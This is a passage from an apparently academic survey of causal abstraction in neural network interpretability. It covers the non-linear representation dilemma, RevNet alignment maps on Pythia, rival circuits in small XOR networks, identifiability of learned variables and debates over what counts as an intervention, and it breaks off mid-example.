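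Theorem 1 states that if an algorithm and a network meet five assumptions, the algorithm is an "input-restricted distributed abstraction" of the network. "Distributed" means that it is an abstraction-under-translation, which may use any one-to-one alignment map for each layer. "Input-restricted" means that the test covers interchange interventions, alone or in combination, but not values that no run could produce. Under all these interventions, the network's answer must be the same as the algorithm's. The assumptions are:

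1. **Countable inputs.** We can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. Texts and digital images meet this condition, but vectors of arbitrary real numbers do not.
2. **No lost information.** Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
3. **Reachable answers.** In every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation vector that makes the rest of the network give that answer, without a tie.
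4. **Matchable ordering.** Each variable of the algorithm can have a neuron of its own, with causes before effects, and every layer has at least one neuron left over.
5. **A solved task.** The network gives the right answer on every input.

"Any algorithm" here means any algorithm for the task the network solves. A network trained on the equality task can't be read as playing chess, but it can be read as using any method of judging equality that fits into its layers. Putnam wanted the same conclusion for automata with inputs and outputs. The conditions are similar too, since the fifth assumption requires the right behaviour and the second makes every layer a memory of the input.

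Some networks fail these conditions. The counting network with a single hidden unit fails the second because many inputs have the same count. But Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights and unlimited numerical precision meets the second condition with probability 1. A language model can fail the third if the design of its last layer prevents some tokens from ever being the top choice, though Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

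### How the proof builds its map

In the proof, every coordinate carries a complete record of the input. For example, suppose a network solves the equality task with binary objects, and one of its layers has just two neurons. The map replaces these neurons with two new coordinates, u and w, where u represents the algorithm's variable and w is left over.

We number the sixteen inputs by reading each as a binary number, so (1, 1, 0, 1) is 13 and (1, 0, 0, 0) is 8. The map sends the activations for input 13 to u = 13 and w = 13, those for input 8 to u = 8 and w = 8, and so on. This is possible because, by the second assumption, each input has its own activations. Since u identifies the whole input, it determines the value of B1 and of every other variable in any algorithm for the task.

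Now we take 13 as the base and 8 as the source, and swap u. This gives u = 8 and w = 13, which no ordinary run produces, so we can choose which activations it stands for. Suppose the algorithm computes B1 and then does the rest in one step. B1 is 0 in the source, and the second pair in the base doesn't match, so the algorithm answers "yes". By the third assumption, there is an activation vector from which the network answers "yes", and we let u = 8 and w = 13 stand for that vector.

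If the algorithm's variable is instead a copy of the first object, the same swap should leave the answer at "no", because the first object is 1 in both inputs. We therefore let u = 8 and w = 13 stand for a vector from which the network answers "no". The network, the layer, the inputs and the swap are the same in both cases, and the answer differs because we wrote a different one into the map.

Of the 256 combinations of u and w, 16 occur in ordinary runs. We fill in the other 240 in the same way, using different activations each time so that the map stays one-to-one. We can't run out of activations, because a small enough change to a vector doesn't change the network's answer, so infinitely many vectors produce each answer. If the algorithm has variables in several layers, the proof repeats the procedure layer by layer, using the spare coordinates to preserve the values of earlier variables.

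The network itself contributes little. It produces different activations for different inputs, answers correctly when nobody intervenes, and has some activations that lead to each answer. The result of a swap comes from a table of the algorithm's answers that we built into the map.

The construction closely resembles the false implementation that Chalmers's remedy failed to rule out, in which every component records everything. Chalmers could dismiss that system because its records soon become too large to fit in the universe. The theorem avoids this problem by treating activations as real numbers, since one number with unlimited digits can hold a record of any length. Actual computers store only a limited number of digits. A 32-bit coordinate has about 4.3 billion possible values, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 125 trillion three-token texts. With coordinates of that size, the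 proof's map could not cover all of even these short texts, though it could cover any test set a researcher would use.

### Maps learned in practice

A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also searched for maps by gradient descent. They compared three kinds: the identity map, which leaves the neurons as they are; the rotations and reflections that DAS uses; and reversible networks, or RevNets. A RevNet is a neural network that can be run backwards exactly, so it is one-to-one and therefore a permissible map. Adding layers or units makes it more flexible. They scored all the maps on interventions that they had not used in the search.

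The network trained on the equality task had three hidden layers of 16 units and an accuracy above 99 per cent. With rotations as the alignment maps, the IIA for B1 and B2 dropped substantially in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. With a ten-layer RevNet, it was nearly perfect in all three layers. A flexible enough map can therefore recover the two separate comparisons even in the third layer, although the drop with rotations had suggested that the network combines them earlier.

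The same method worked on untrained networks. In the first layer of one, where guessing would score about 50 per cent, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80 per cent in the best of five runs. As training went on, simpler maps gradually reached similar accuracy.

In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained networks to use an algorithm they had chosen. The input is three pairs of objects. Let P, Q and R record whether the first, second and third pairs match. The correct answer is "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", which is logically the same as "Q and (P or R)". The first algorithm computes "P and Q" and "Q and R" as its internal variables, while the second computes "Q" and "P or R". One network was trained to store the first algorithm's variables in assigned neurons of its second layer. With rotations in that layer, the first algorithm scored perfectly and the second about 0.75. With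 a RevNet, the difference almost disappeared. When a network was trained on the second algorithm instead, that algorithm scored perfectly with rotations and the first scored about 0.65, but both scored perfectly with a RevNet. So even when a network has been built to use one of the algorithms, the RevNet scores don't show which one.

The largest experiments used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to identify the person who receives something. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and the text continues "Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. If the order is ABAB, the algorithm answers with the second name introduced. If it is ABBA, the algorithm answers with the first. The experiments searched for this variable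 in the middle layer and gave it half of the layer's dimensions.

Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, yet RevNets reached an IIA of 100 per cent on untrained models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models become saturated late in training, so that their activations point in similar directions and the information the map needs is harder to extract.

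Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through its training. The model began to learn the task only around step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet scored almost perfectly from the start. Rotations' scores roughly followed the model's progress and came close to perfect only when it was fully trained. In five other training runs of this model, RevNets usually scored perfectly, but in one run the search failed even though the model had learned the task. They suspect they had not tuned the search well enough.

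### What the map adds to an untrained network

The theorem does not cover the untrained networks because they violate its fifth assumption. An exact abstraction must match the network even without interventions, and these networks often answer wrongly in that case, so no algorithm that solves the task can be an exact abstraction of them. Their IIA can still be perfect because IIA counts only runs with a swap, and in those runs the activations pass through the map.

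When both sentences in a swap have the order ABBA, the variable keeps its value, so the algorithm predicts the correct answer for the base sentence. The test allows only the two names as answers, so an untrained model that guesses will get about half of these sentences wrong. If the IIA is 100 per cent, the model gets them all right after the swap, which means the swap has corrected many of its answers even though it was supposed to leave the variable unchanged.

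An untrained model contains no rule for choosing the right name, so the rule must come from the map. The search made two passes through a million interventions, each labelled with the algorithm's answer, and adjusted the map until the model's outputs matched those answers. The model only had to have a different state for each sentence and some activations that produce each name. The map's success on the untrained model did not carry over to names absent from the map's training data. With the smallest untrained model, the map's error stayed flat for thousands of steps and then dropped suddenly. Networks sometimes show the same pattern when they learn a task, so we would expect it if the map was learning the task.

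Rotations sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that a rotation may also "learn the task". A rotation is far less flexible than a RevNet, but its IIA can still come partly from fitting the rotation rather than from the model.

### The algorithm that stayed near 50 per cent

One result seems to contradict the theorem. For the equality task, Sutter and colleagues also tested an algorithm whose only variable is a copy of the first object. Its IIA stayed around 50 per cent with every kind of map, including RevNets.

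They first measured the IIA on the search's own training examples. With 1.28 million examples, it did not exceed 0.55, but with only 1,000 it rose above 0.99. They concluded that the RevNet could memorise a small table but was probably too small for the complicated map that the proof describes. To check whether the trained network kept its inputs distinct, they then ran it on 1.28 million random inputs and repeated this with ten random seeds. They never found two inputs with the same activations, so the activations apparently still contained the first object's identity.

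The distances between activations may explain why this map is hard to learn. Among the raw inputs, the closest pair with the same values of B1 and B2 was about half as far apart as the closest pair with different values. By the third layer, the closest same-value pair was about 45 times closer together than the closest different-value pair. The network moves inputs closer together when they differ only in ways irrelevant to the two comparisons, so a map that recovers the first object has to magnify tiny differences. Consistent with this, RevNets had some success with the first-object algorithm early in the network's training, especially in the third layer, but this success faded in the second half of training.

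The algorithms we can find with a map of limited size depend partly on how the network arranges its activations. The theorem doesn't account for this information about the network because it puts no limit on the map's complexity. But a RevNet large enough for the first object would also remove this difference, so the failure doesn't show that the network lacks the variable under the theorem's definition.

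### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only rotations, they assume that networks store variables linearly, and they will miss any variable stored in another way. If they allow every one-to-one map, they can find any algorithm for the task. Between these extremes, more complex maps tend to score higher, and no accepted principle determines how much added complexity a higher score justifies. Researchers had the same argument about probes, where a powerful probe may memorise a property that the network does not use, and they never settled it.

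The theorem does not make results with rotations trivial. No rotation finds B1 in M*, and in the experiments above, rotations distinguished the algorithm that a network was trained to use from its rival. But causal abstraction by itself gives no reason to allow only rotations. That reason has to come from evidence about how networks store information, and the evidence is mixed. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's size. In 2025, they knew of no causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. This is limited evidence that such models store variables linearly, because most of the searches they cite assumed linearity from the start.

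Using causal abstraction to find out how networks store variables is therefore circular if the method already assumes an answer. Sutter and colleagues note that results with rotations followed the progress of the largest Pythia model more closely than results with RevNets did, which inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis. But they admit they can't turn this intuition into an argument. They advise deciding case by case, using linear maps where there is reason to believe the variables are linear.

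### Are the levers any use?

Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the theorem could be good news. They compare it to results such as Conant and Ashby's 1970 argument that anything that regulates a system well must contain a model of it. In such results, an agent's successful behaviour implies that it has a certain internal structure. Similarly, the theorem guarantees that a network that solves a task has a set of levers for controlling it, one for each variable of any suitable algorithm. The proof shows how to build these levers, and we can move one without disturbing the others.

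Geiger, Harding and Icard applied a standard from the philosopher James Woodward to M*, and by that standard the levers explain something. They are inclined to say that abstraction-under-translation is sufficient as well as necessary for implementing an algorithm, at least when we want to explain only one precisely defined behaviour. They accept that predicting what a system will do in new circumstances requires limits on the map.

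They also concede that the levers may be too complicated for anyone to build or operate. As evidence, they say that Sutter and colleagues could not extract them from networks with several layers. That claim is too broad, because the search failed for the copy of the first object but succeeded for B1 and B2 in all three layers of the equality network. How hard the levers are to find depends on the algorithm and the size of the map.

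A more serious problem is that the proof's interventions only give us control over the output, which we already had from the assumption that every answer is reachable. To set B1 to 0 on the input (1, 1, 0, 1), we look up the algorithm's answer, "yes", in the table and write in activations that make the network output "yes". We could choose those activations without mentioning B1, as long as we knew which answer we wanted. The intervention gives the correct result for B1 = 0 only because we supplied that result when we built the map.

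The comparison with Conant and Ashby has a similar weakness. If successful behaviour showed that an agent contains one particular model, that would tell us something about the agent. Here, successful behaviour and a few modest conditions are enough to let us intervene on the network as if it compared the first pair, copied the first object, or used any other method that fits into it. The theorem shows that a researcher can in principle control the network in terms of B1, but it gives no reason to think that the network reaches its own answers by comparing the first pair.

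## If a variable fits a network, is it the only one that fits?

Sutter and colleagues' theorem relies on maps flexible enough to contain the algorithm's answers. A researcher could instead match each variable only to particular neurons, separate 0 from 1 with a simple threshold, and require a perfect score. These restrictions would exclude the map in the proof, but they could still leave several accounts of the same network that disagree about which variables it has or where they are.

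### Listing every candidate

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes a search for rival variables in networks small enough for researchers to list the candidates. The networks learned Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are 0 or 1. The main example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network cannot compute XOR in a single step. It could first compute whether at least one input is 1 (A OR B) and whether at least one is 0 (A NAND B), and then check that both conditions hold.

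The team tried two strategies on a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The first starts with a circuit. They deleted every possible combination of neurons and connections, and kept the circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by putting a threshold on its activation. The second starts with an algorithm. They wrote down a formula for XOR and searched for neurons that matched its intermediate variables with an IIA of 1.

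| Question | Result for one XOR network |
|---|---|
| How many circuits do the task perfectly? | 85 |
| How many readings does a circuit have? | 535.8 on average |
| How many algorithms have an IIA of 1? | Both of the two tried |
| In how many places do these algorithms fit? | 159 in total |

The team repeated the search on networks with hidden layers of two to five neurons. As the layers grew, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places for an algorithm from 8 to 3,700, excluding networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one place for an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on up to four functions at once reduced these numbers, but training it to a much lower error made little difference.

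The paper calls two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. By this definition, two circuits that differ by one dispensable connection are incompatible, so the totals exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. An appendix lists the matches for another XOR network of the same size. Of 56 formulas, four had an IIA of 1, but swapping 0 and 1 in some of the variables turns two of them into the other two. Of the two algorithms that remain, one combines A OR B with A NAND B, and the other does the same and then needlessly checks A OR B again.

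### Two readings of one circuit

Some of the rivals are conflicting explanations of how the network works. In the appendix's network, one circuit has 24 readings. The table compares two of these readings for the circuit's last two hidden neurons, u and v.

| A, B | First reading: u, v | Second reading: u, v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
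| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |

In the first reading, u records whether the inputs are equal, and the output is the opposite of u. In the second, v records whether the inputs differ, and the output copies v. The readings differ only in the row for (0, 0), where both neurons have middling activations. On that input, u counts as 1 with a threshold of 0.151 and as 0 with a threshold of 0.397. Likewise, v counts as 1 with a threshold of 0.777 and as 0 with a threshold of 0.987.

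Both readings give the right output on all four inputs, so the circuit-first strategy, which checks only ordinary runs, can't distinguish them. We could test them by running the network on (0, 1) and copying in the activation of u from (1, 1). In both readings, this changes u from 0 to 1. The output should then change to 0 under the first reading but stay at 1 under the second, so this single swap would rule out at least one of them.

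Interventions are one reason the algorithm-first strategy leaves far fewer competing explanations. In networks of this size, the team found an average of about 107,000 interpretations of circuits but only about ten places where algorithms fit. The algorithm-first search also considered fewer candidates, so interventions don't account for the whole difference.

### Two places for one variable

Even with an IIA of 1, a variable can fit more than one location in a network. In the appendix's network, the first hidden layer has three neurons, which we can call a, b and c. The algorithm that combines A OR B with A NAND B fits this layer in two ways. Neuron c holds A NAND B in both, but A OR B is in neuron a in one and neuron b in the other.

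The perfect scores do not mean that the network holds two copies of A OR B. Each row of the next table shows a swap of one neuron and which input each activation comes from.

| Swap | a | b | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 0), a from (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Base (0, 1), b from (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |

The output must be 1 in the first row because a passes every test for A OR B, and 0 in the second because b also passes them. The two rows differ only in c, so c must have different activations on (0, 0) and (0, 1), even though A NAND B is 1 on both.

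We also get the second row if we start from (0, 0) and copy in both a and c from (0, 1). If a held A OR B and c held A NAND B, both variables would then be 1, so the output should be 1, but it is 0. We can use the first row to rule out b in the same way, by starting from (0, 1) and copying in both b and c from (0, 0). Both locations fail when we swap the two variables together. They got perfect scores because the paper's IIA swaps one variable at a time.

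### What extra assumptions buy

More tests can eliminate rival variables, and so can assumptions about what the variables are like. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Joshi and colleagues also describe identifiability up to an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot distinguish. They give the example of two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but only one is magnetised, so it takes an experiment with a magnet to tell them apart.

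An autoencoder can fit its data perfectly and still leave the variables undetermined. It is a network that learns to compute hidden coordinates from its input with an encoder and to reconstruct the input from them with a decoder. Suppose the input is a sound recording, one coordinate measures speech and the other measures music, and for one recording they are 3 and 1. We can replace them with their sum and difference, 4 and 2. A new decoder can recover 3 and 1 by taking half the sum and half the difference of the new coordinates, then do what the old decoder did. The reconstruction is the same for every recording, so the reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer separate coordinates for speech and music over two mixtures of them.

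The same is true of any reversible remixing. If r is the encoder, q is the decoder and m is a reversible function, then applying m⁻¹ after r and m before q changes the coordinates but not the output:

q(m(m⁻¹(r(x)))) = q(r(x))

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to extract features from language models, also favour coordinates that are mostly zero. This preference rules out many mixtures, but Joshi and colleagues note that several sparse solutions can fit about equally well.

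Researchers in causal representation learning study which assumptions would rule out the mixtures. They usually suppose that some true variables generated the data through an unknown process, and ask when a learner can recover them. Recovery is impossible without further assumptions, and typically requires data from several different interventions on the variables. Often a learner can recover the variables only up to reordering and rescaling, which means that the order and units of the coordinates are arbitrary but no coordinate mixes two variables. One method with such a guarantee, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from pairs of examples that differ in an unknown number of concepts. The guarantee covers only the ways the concepts vary in the data.

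Not every use requires identifying the individual coordinates. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a simple classifier can still work after any linear remixing of the coordinates, while steering may need only the right group of them. Editing a particular piece of knowledge requires the individual coordinates.

### Learning the variables from the activations

Most work on causal abstraction tests an algorithm someone has already proposed. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, instead learn the high-level variables from low-level measurements and prove when the result is unique. They assume a low-rank structure, in which many neurons influence one another only through a small number of factors. If the system has this structure, the factors form a causal abstraction of it.

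To make the factors unique, they add the assumption that every factor has anchors. At least one neuron must feed that factor and no other, and at least one neuron must receive input from that factor and no other. Suppose neuron 1 influences neurons 4 and 6, neuron 2 influences 5 and 6, and neuron 3 influences all three. Two factors can explain this pattern:

- The first receives input from 1 and 3, and feeds 4 and 6.
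- The second receives input from 2 and 3, and feeds 5 and 6.

Neuron 1 feeds only the first factor, so the neurons it influences are exactly the ones that this factor feeds. Neuron 2 likewise identifies the neurons that the second factor feeds, and neurons 4 and 5 identify the neurons that feed each factor. Saulus and colleagues prove that anchors always determine the factors, apart from their order. Requiring anchors is weaker than requiring the separate groups of constructive abstraction, because it allows neurons such as 3 and 6 to be connected to both factors.

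The pattern of influence doesn't determine the factors' values, because any reversible relabelling of a factor's values would work equally well. If each factor is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, only its unit and zero point are undetermined, as when temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

Even with anchors, the unique answer may be useless. In an ordinary network, every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. If we count all these connections, a single factor for each pair of neighbouring layers is enough to explain them, and that factor must summarise an entire layer. The method can find more specific factors only if it treats weak influences as absent. The theory also requires the researcher to know the number of factors in advance.

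In one set of simulations that met the assumptions, the learned factors had average correlations of 0.73 to 0.93 with the true ones. Randomly rotated versions of the true factors scored 0.64 to 0.70, so the method beat an arbitrary mixture, but often not by much. Saulus and colleagues then applied the method to five small networks trained to recognise multiples of 6. One of the three learned factors had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2, and the factors were almost unrelated to irrelevant properties such as divisibility by 5. The connection with divisibility by 3 was much weaker. They did not intervene on the factors, so the experiment shows what the factors encode but not whether the networks use that information.

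### When the learner recovers only blocks

Other methods identify only blocks. They determine which group of coordinates encodes a concept, but not the coordinates within the group. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) examine whether a causal abstraction survives the coordinate changes that such methods can't rule out. They start from an exact constructive abstraction with one block for each concept, and consider only interventions on whole blocks. They prove that every such abstraction survives any reversible change within the blocks, followed by any reordering of interchangeable coordinates, as long as the researcher updates the map from blocks to concepts to match. Any other reversible change destroys at least one such abstraction.

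Suppose two binary coordinates, x1 and x2, each encode one concept, and we re-describe them as y1 = x1 XOR x2 and y2 = x2. The first concept now depends on both new coordinates, so holding x1 at 0 means setting y1 equal to y2 rather than to a constant. The translation that produced B1 and B2 in circuit M* mixed D1 and D2 in the same way.

The theorem supports an abstraction that someone already has, but it doesn't rule out others that fit the same blocks. To illustrate the theorem, Zaghw and colleagues trained a reference autoencoder and ten others on synthetic data with two known concepts. Only four of the ten reconstructed the data accurately enough to use. When the team transferred edits of one concept from the reference to these four, the results were close to the intended ones, with an error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 without any edit. The autoencoders had the same structure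 as the process that generated the data, and the team used examples with known concept values to label the blocks. Researchers who study a language model seldom have either advantage.

### Do the rivals matter?

A pragmatic researcher might accept any explanation that supports prediction and control, even if others work equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* compares such rival explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. This reply works for rivals that agree about every intervention anyone will perform, but not for the two readings of u and v, which predict opposite results of the same swap.

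Joshi and colleagues object that rival explanations can also predict the same results on current tests but different results later. Success on a test supports conclusions about new situations only if the test rules out internal explanations that would pass it but fail in those situations. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question.

Explanatory pluralists hold that several explanations of one thing can coexist when they serve different purposes or describe it at different levels. For example, describing a network as comparing pairs of objects does not conflict with describing its matrix multiplications. But the paper's definition of "incompatible" fixes both the purpose and the kind of simplification, so pluralism gives no reason to accept both "the output depends only on u" and "the output depends only on v". A further question is whether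 rival explanations that agree on every possible test would count against the variables being real.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose counting two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Two interpretations can therefore fit the same network without being equivalent. The two readings of u and v are different by this standard, because we could build a network whose output uses only u.

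Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence without stating the interpretations. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task, then check whether a variant's activations resemble those of its original more closely than those of the other network. The score, called congruity, is near 1 if this comparison cannot distinguish the networks and near 0 if it always can.

Sun and Toneva tested the congruity score on six hand-written programs that check whether ten numbers are a reordering of 1 to 10, with 100 networks for each program. Four of the programs sort the numbers and two count them. Congruity was high between networks running the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task of identifying who receives something, it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13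 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. However, Sun and Toneva used the circuits from those studies to decide which parts they could safely alter, so the agreement is not fully independent evidence.

### Larger networks

The networks in the XOR experiments had only a handful of neurons, and larger ones might have fewer valid circuits. The same team trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The final part of this network, which had three layers of three neurons before the output, had 3,209 valid circuits. If the rest of the network contains even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. But the part the team searched was about as small as the XOR networks, so this is only weak evidence of how many valid circuits a large layer would have.

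In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested language models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters on questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step gives Simba, and the second gives the answer, Scar. The study responded to an example in Cammarata's essay on neurons, in which removing 18 neurons changed a larger model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets by copying in activations from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?").

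Across three models, copying the activations of all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate step in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do this alone. Such alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model weakly preferred the right answer, but in 4 of the 13 where its preference was strong. Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs confirmation. Activations from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer, so part of the effect was general disruption, and the subsets are not necessarily alternative locations for a variable.

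Yavuz also found a case where a better control ruled out the interpretation that 12 neurons in one model store the capital of a country. Setting these neurons to zero in a multiple-choice test about capital cities reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for new questions. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question.

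Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for rival circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence. If "A B C D" appears and "A B C" comes up again later, the next token should be D. They used sets of tokens from four frequency bands and a mixed control set, and extracted three circuits for each set in each model, 75 in total.

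The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. The differences therefore don't necessarily mean that the models use different mechanisms for rare and common tokens. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most frequency bands achieved at least 99 per cent of the full circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also produced different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks from a set of interchangeable circuits.

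Their method can detect different mechanisms when they exist. It found differences in both structure and function in small transformers they had trained to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In the Pythia models, they tested only connections between whole components, so mechanisms could still differ at particular token positions or inside a component.

These results extend the finding of many circuits from the XOR networks to language models. The finding is milder here because the circuits appear to do the same thing. Neither Yavuz nor Bayat Makou and colleagues compared rival algorithms, so we don't know whether a large network that passes every test for B1 would also pass every test for a variable that conflicts with B1.

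## When does editing activations count as setting the variable?

Every test of B1 relies on an edit that is supposed to set B1 to some value. If the network's answer then differs from the algorithm's, the network may lack B1, or the edit may have done something other than set B1. If the answers agree, the edit may still have produced the right answer through connections that play no part in ordinary runs. We need to know which edits count as setting the variable before we can interpret either result.

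### A prediction that cannot fail

The same problem arises outside neural networks, because an intervention is an operation on a causal model, while an action is something a person does to a real system. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) illustrate this with a dialogue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* Omar has measured two quantities, A and B. Both average 0, their variances are 1 and 2 respectively, and their covariance is 1, so they tend to rise and fall together. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A will vary exactly as before.

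Omar's action leaves B varying around 0 with a variance of 7, and Sofia points out that B isn't 5. His next attempt makes B 5 every time, but A is now always 1. Sofia objects that he has intervened on A as well, and asks for an action that leaves A alone. Omar finds one that makes B 5 while A varies as before, and Sofia says she was right.

Suppose B causes A. Given the measurements, A would then be half of B plus noise, so an action that set B to 5 and did nothing else would raise A's average to 2.5. Sofia would reject this action too, because it changed A. She accepts only actions that leave A unchanged, so her prediction comes true whichever quantity is the cause.

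Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this trap is hard to avoid. They consider rules for deciding which actions count as which interventions, and list four requirements that all seem reasonable:

1. If an action has exactly the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
2. One action cannot count as two interventions with different predicted results.
3. Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the researcher has chosen to model.
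4. An action that creates dependencies ruled out by the model's causal diagram does not count as an intervention.

Suppose a rule counts Omar's action, which made A 1 and B 5, as "set B to 5". Sofia's model also allows the intervention "set A to 1 and B to 5", which predicts what happened, so under these requirements the action must count as that intervention too. But the two interventions predict different things about A, and one action can't be both. Leaving the joint intervention out of the model doesn't help, because whether the action counts as "set B to 5" must not depend on what else the model covers. The same argument applies to every action that changes the variables' distribution. If the results fit the diagram, some intervention in the model predicts them.

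For such actions, Sofia's rule is therefore the only one that meets all four requirements. Under this rule, an action counts as an intervention exactly when it has the predicted results, so every causal model that fits the passive measurements passes every experiment.

A researcher has to give up at least one requirement to learn anything from experiments. We could count an action as setting B whenever it gives B the right value, whatever else it does. One action can then count as several interventions, and the action that made A equal 1 refutes Sofia's model. But it would do so even if A does cause B. Under this rule, any action that changes two variables at once can make a correct model look wrong.

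Another option is to count only the simplest action that gives the variable its value. If we want to know what smoking a pack of cigarettes over a week does to the heart, we would not count volunteers who also took up exercise to compensate. But someone has to define "simplest", and whether the model is correct can depend on the definition. In one of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, a person chooses among six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Two of the left positions bring a reward and one brings a penalty, so the model predicts a reward two times in three for going left. The model is correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick a left position at random, but wrong if it is to take the fewest steps, because the person then always ends up at the position with the penalty.

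### Woodward's conditions

The philosopher James Woodward defined interventions without referring to a model's predictions. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), a manipulation counts as an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

- It causes X to take its value.
- It overrides everything else that normally determines X.
- It affects Y only through X, if at all.
- It is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that acts by a route outside X.

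The experiment on smokers who take up exercise fails the third condition, because it also affects their hearts through the exercise. Sofia could appeal to the same condition, since Omar's action may have affected A without going through B. But she would need evidence about how the action worked, and she looked only at the result.

To check the conditions, we already need some causal knowledge. Woodward accepts this but argues that the circle isn't vicious, because we don't need to know whether X causes Y, which is what we're trying to find out. Jørgensen and colleagues cite the philosopher Michael Baumgartner's objection that the definition still leads to a regress. To establish that a manipulation causes X, we need an intervention on the manipulation, and then we have to establish that this second intervention also meets the conditions.

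### How far the problem reaches into networks

Jørgensen and colleagues argue that causal abstraction faces a similar regress. To use its intervention map, we must already know which low-level intervention an action carried out, which seems to require a model at a still lower level. They treat neural networks as an exception because a network is itself built as a causal model, and there is no doubt about what it means to intervene on a neuron.

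An edit to a neuron also meets Woodward's conditions almost trivially. The program replaces the value that the neuron's formula would give and directly changes nothing else, and the researcher can choose the new value independently of everything else in the run. An edit to B1 may not meet the conditions, because the activations that a researcher overwrites to set B1 may also hold other information that affects the answer. The edit would then change the answer by a route outside B1.

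A researcher can also do what Sofia did. When an edit meant to set B1 to 0 gives the wrong answer, the researcher can decide that it must have disturbed B2 as well and look for another edit. DAS does this automatically by adjusting its rotation until the edits have the predicted results. The method avoids circularity because the finished rotation stays fixed. It specifies in advance which edit counts as setting B1 on a new input, so the prediction can fail, as it did when Wu and colleagues tried new prompts on an untrained network. The map in Sutter and colleagues' proof cannot fail, much as Sofia cannot, because it covers every input and already contains the algorithm's answers.

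The uncertainty grows as the high-level description becomes vaguer. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of making a language model more honest. A developer could use any of several training methods, and there is no shared practice for deciding whether they all count as the same intervention.

### A patch that works through an idle unit

A fixed map that predicts well on new inputs can still depend on edits with a strange effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found such edits among those that patch a single direction in activation space. Their smallest example is a network with one input, x, three hidden units, and an output that copies the input:

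h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x
y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3

Unit h1 responds to the input but is disconnected because its weight in the output is 0. Unit h2 could change the output but is dormant because it is 0 on every input. The input reaches the output through h3.

Now take 1 as the base input and 5 as the source. We patch the diagonal direction between h1 and h2 by setting the sum h1 + h2 to its source value and keeping the difference h1 − h2 unchanged. The sum rises from 1 to 5 and the difference stays at 1, so h1 becomes 3 and h2 becomes 2.

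| What comes from the source | h1, h2, h3 | y |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
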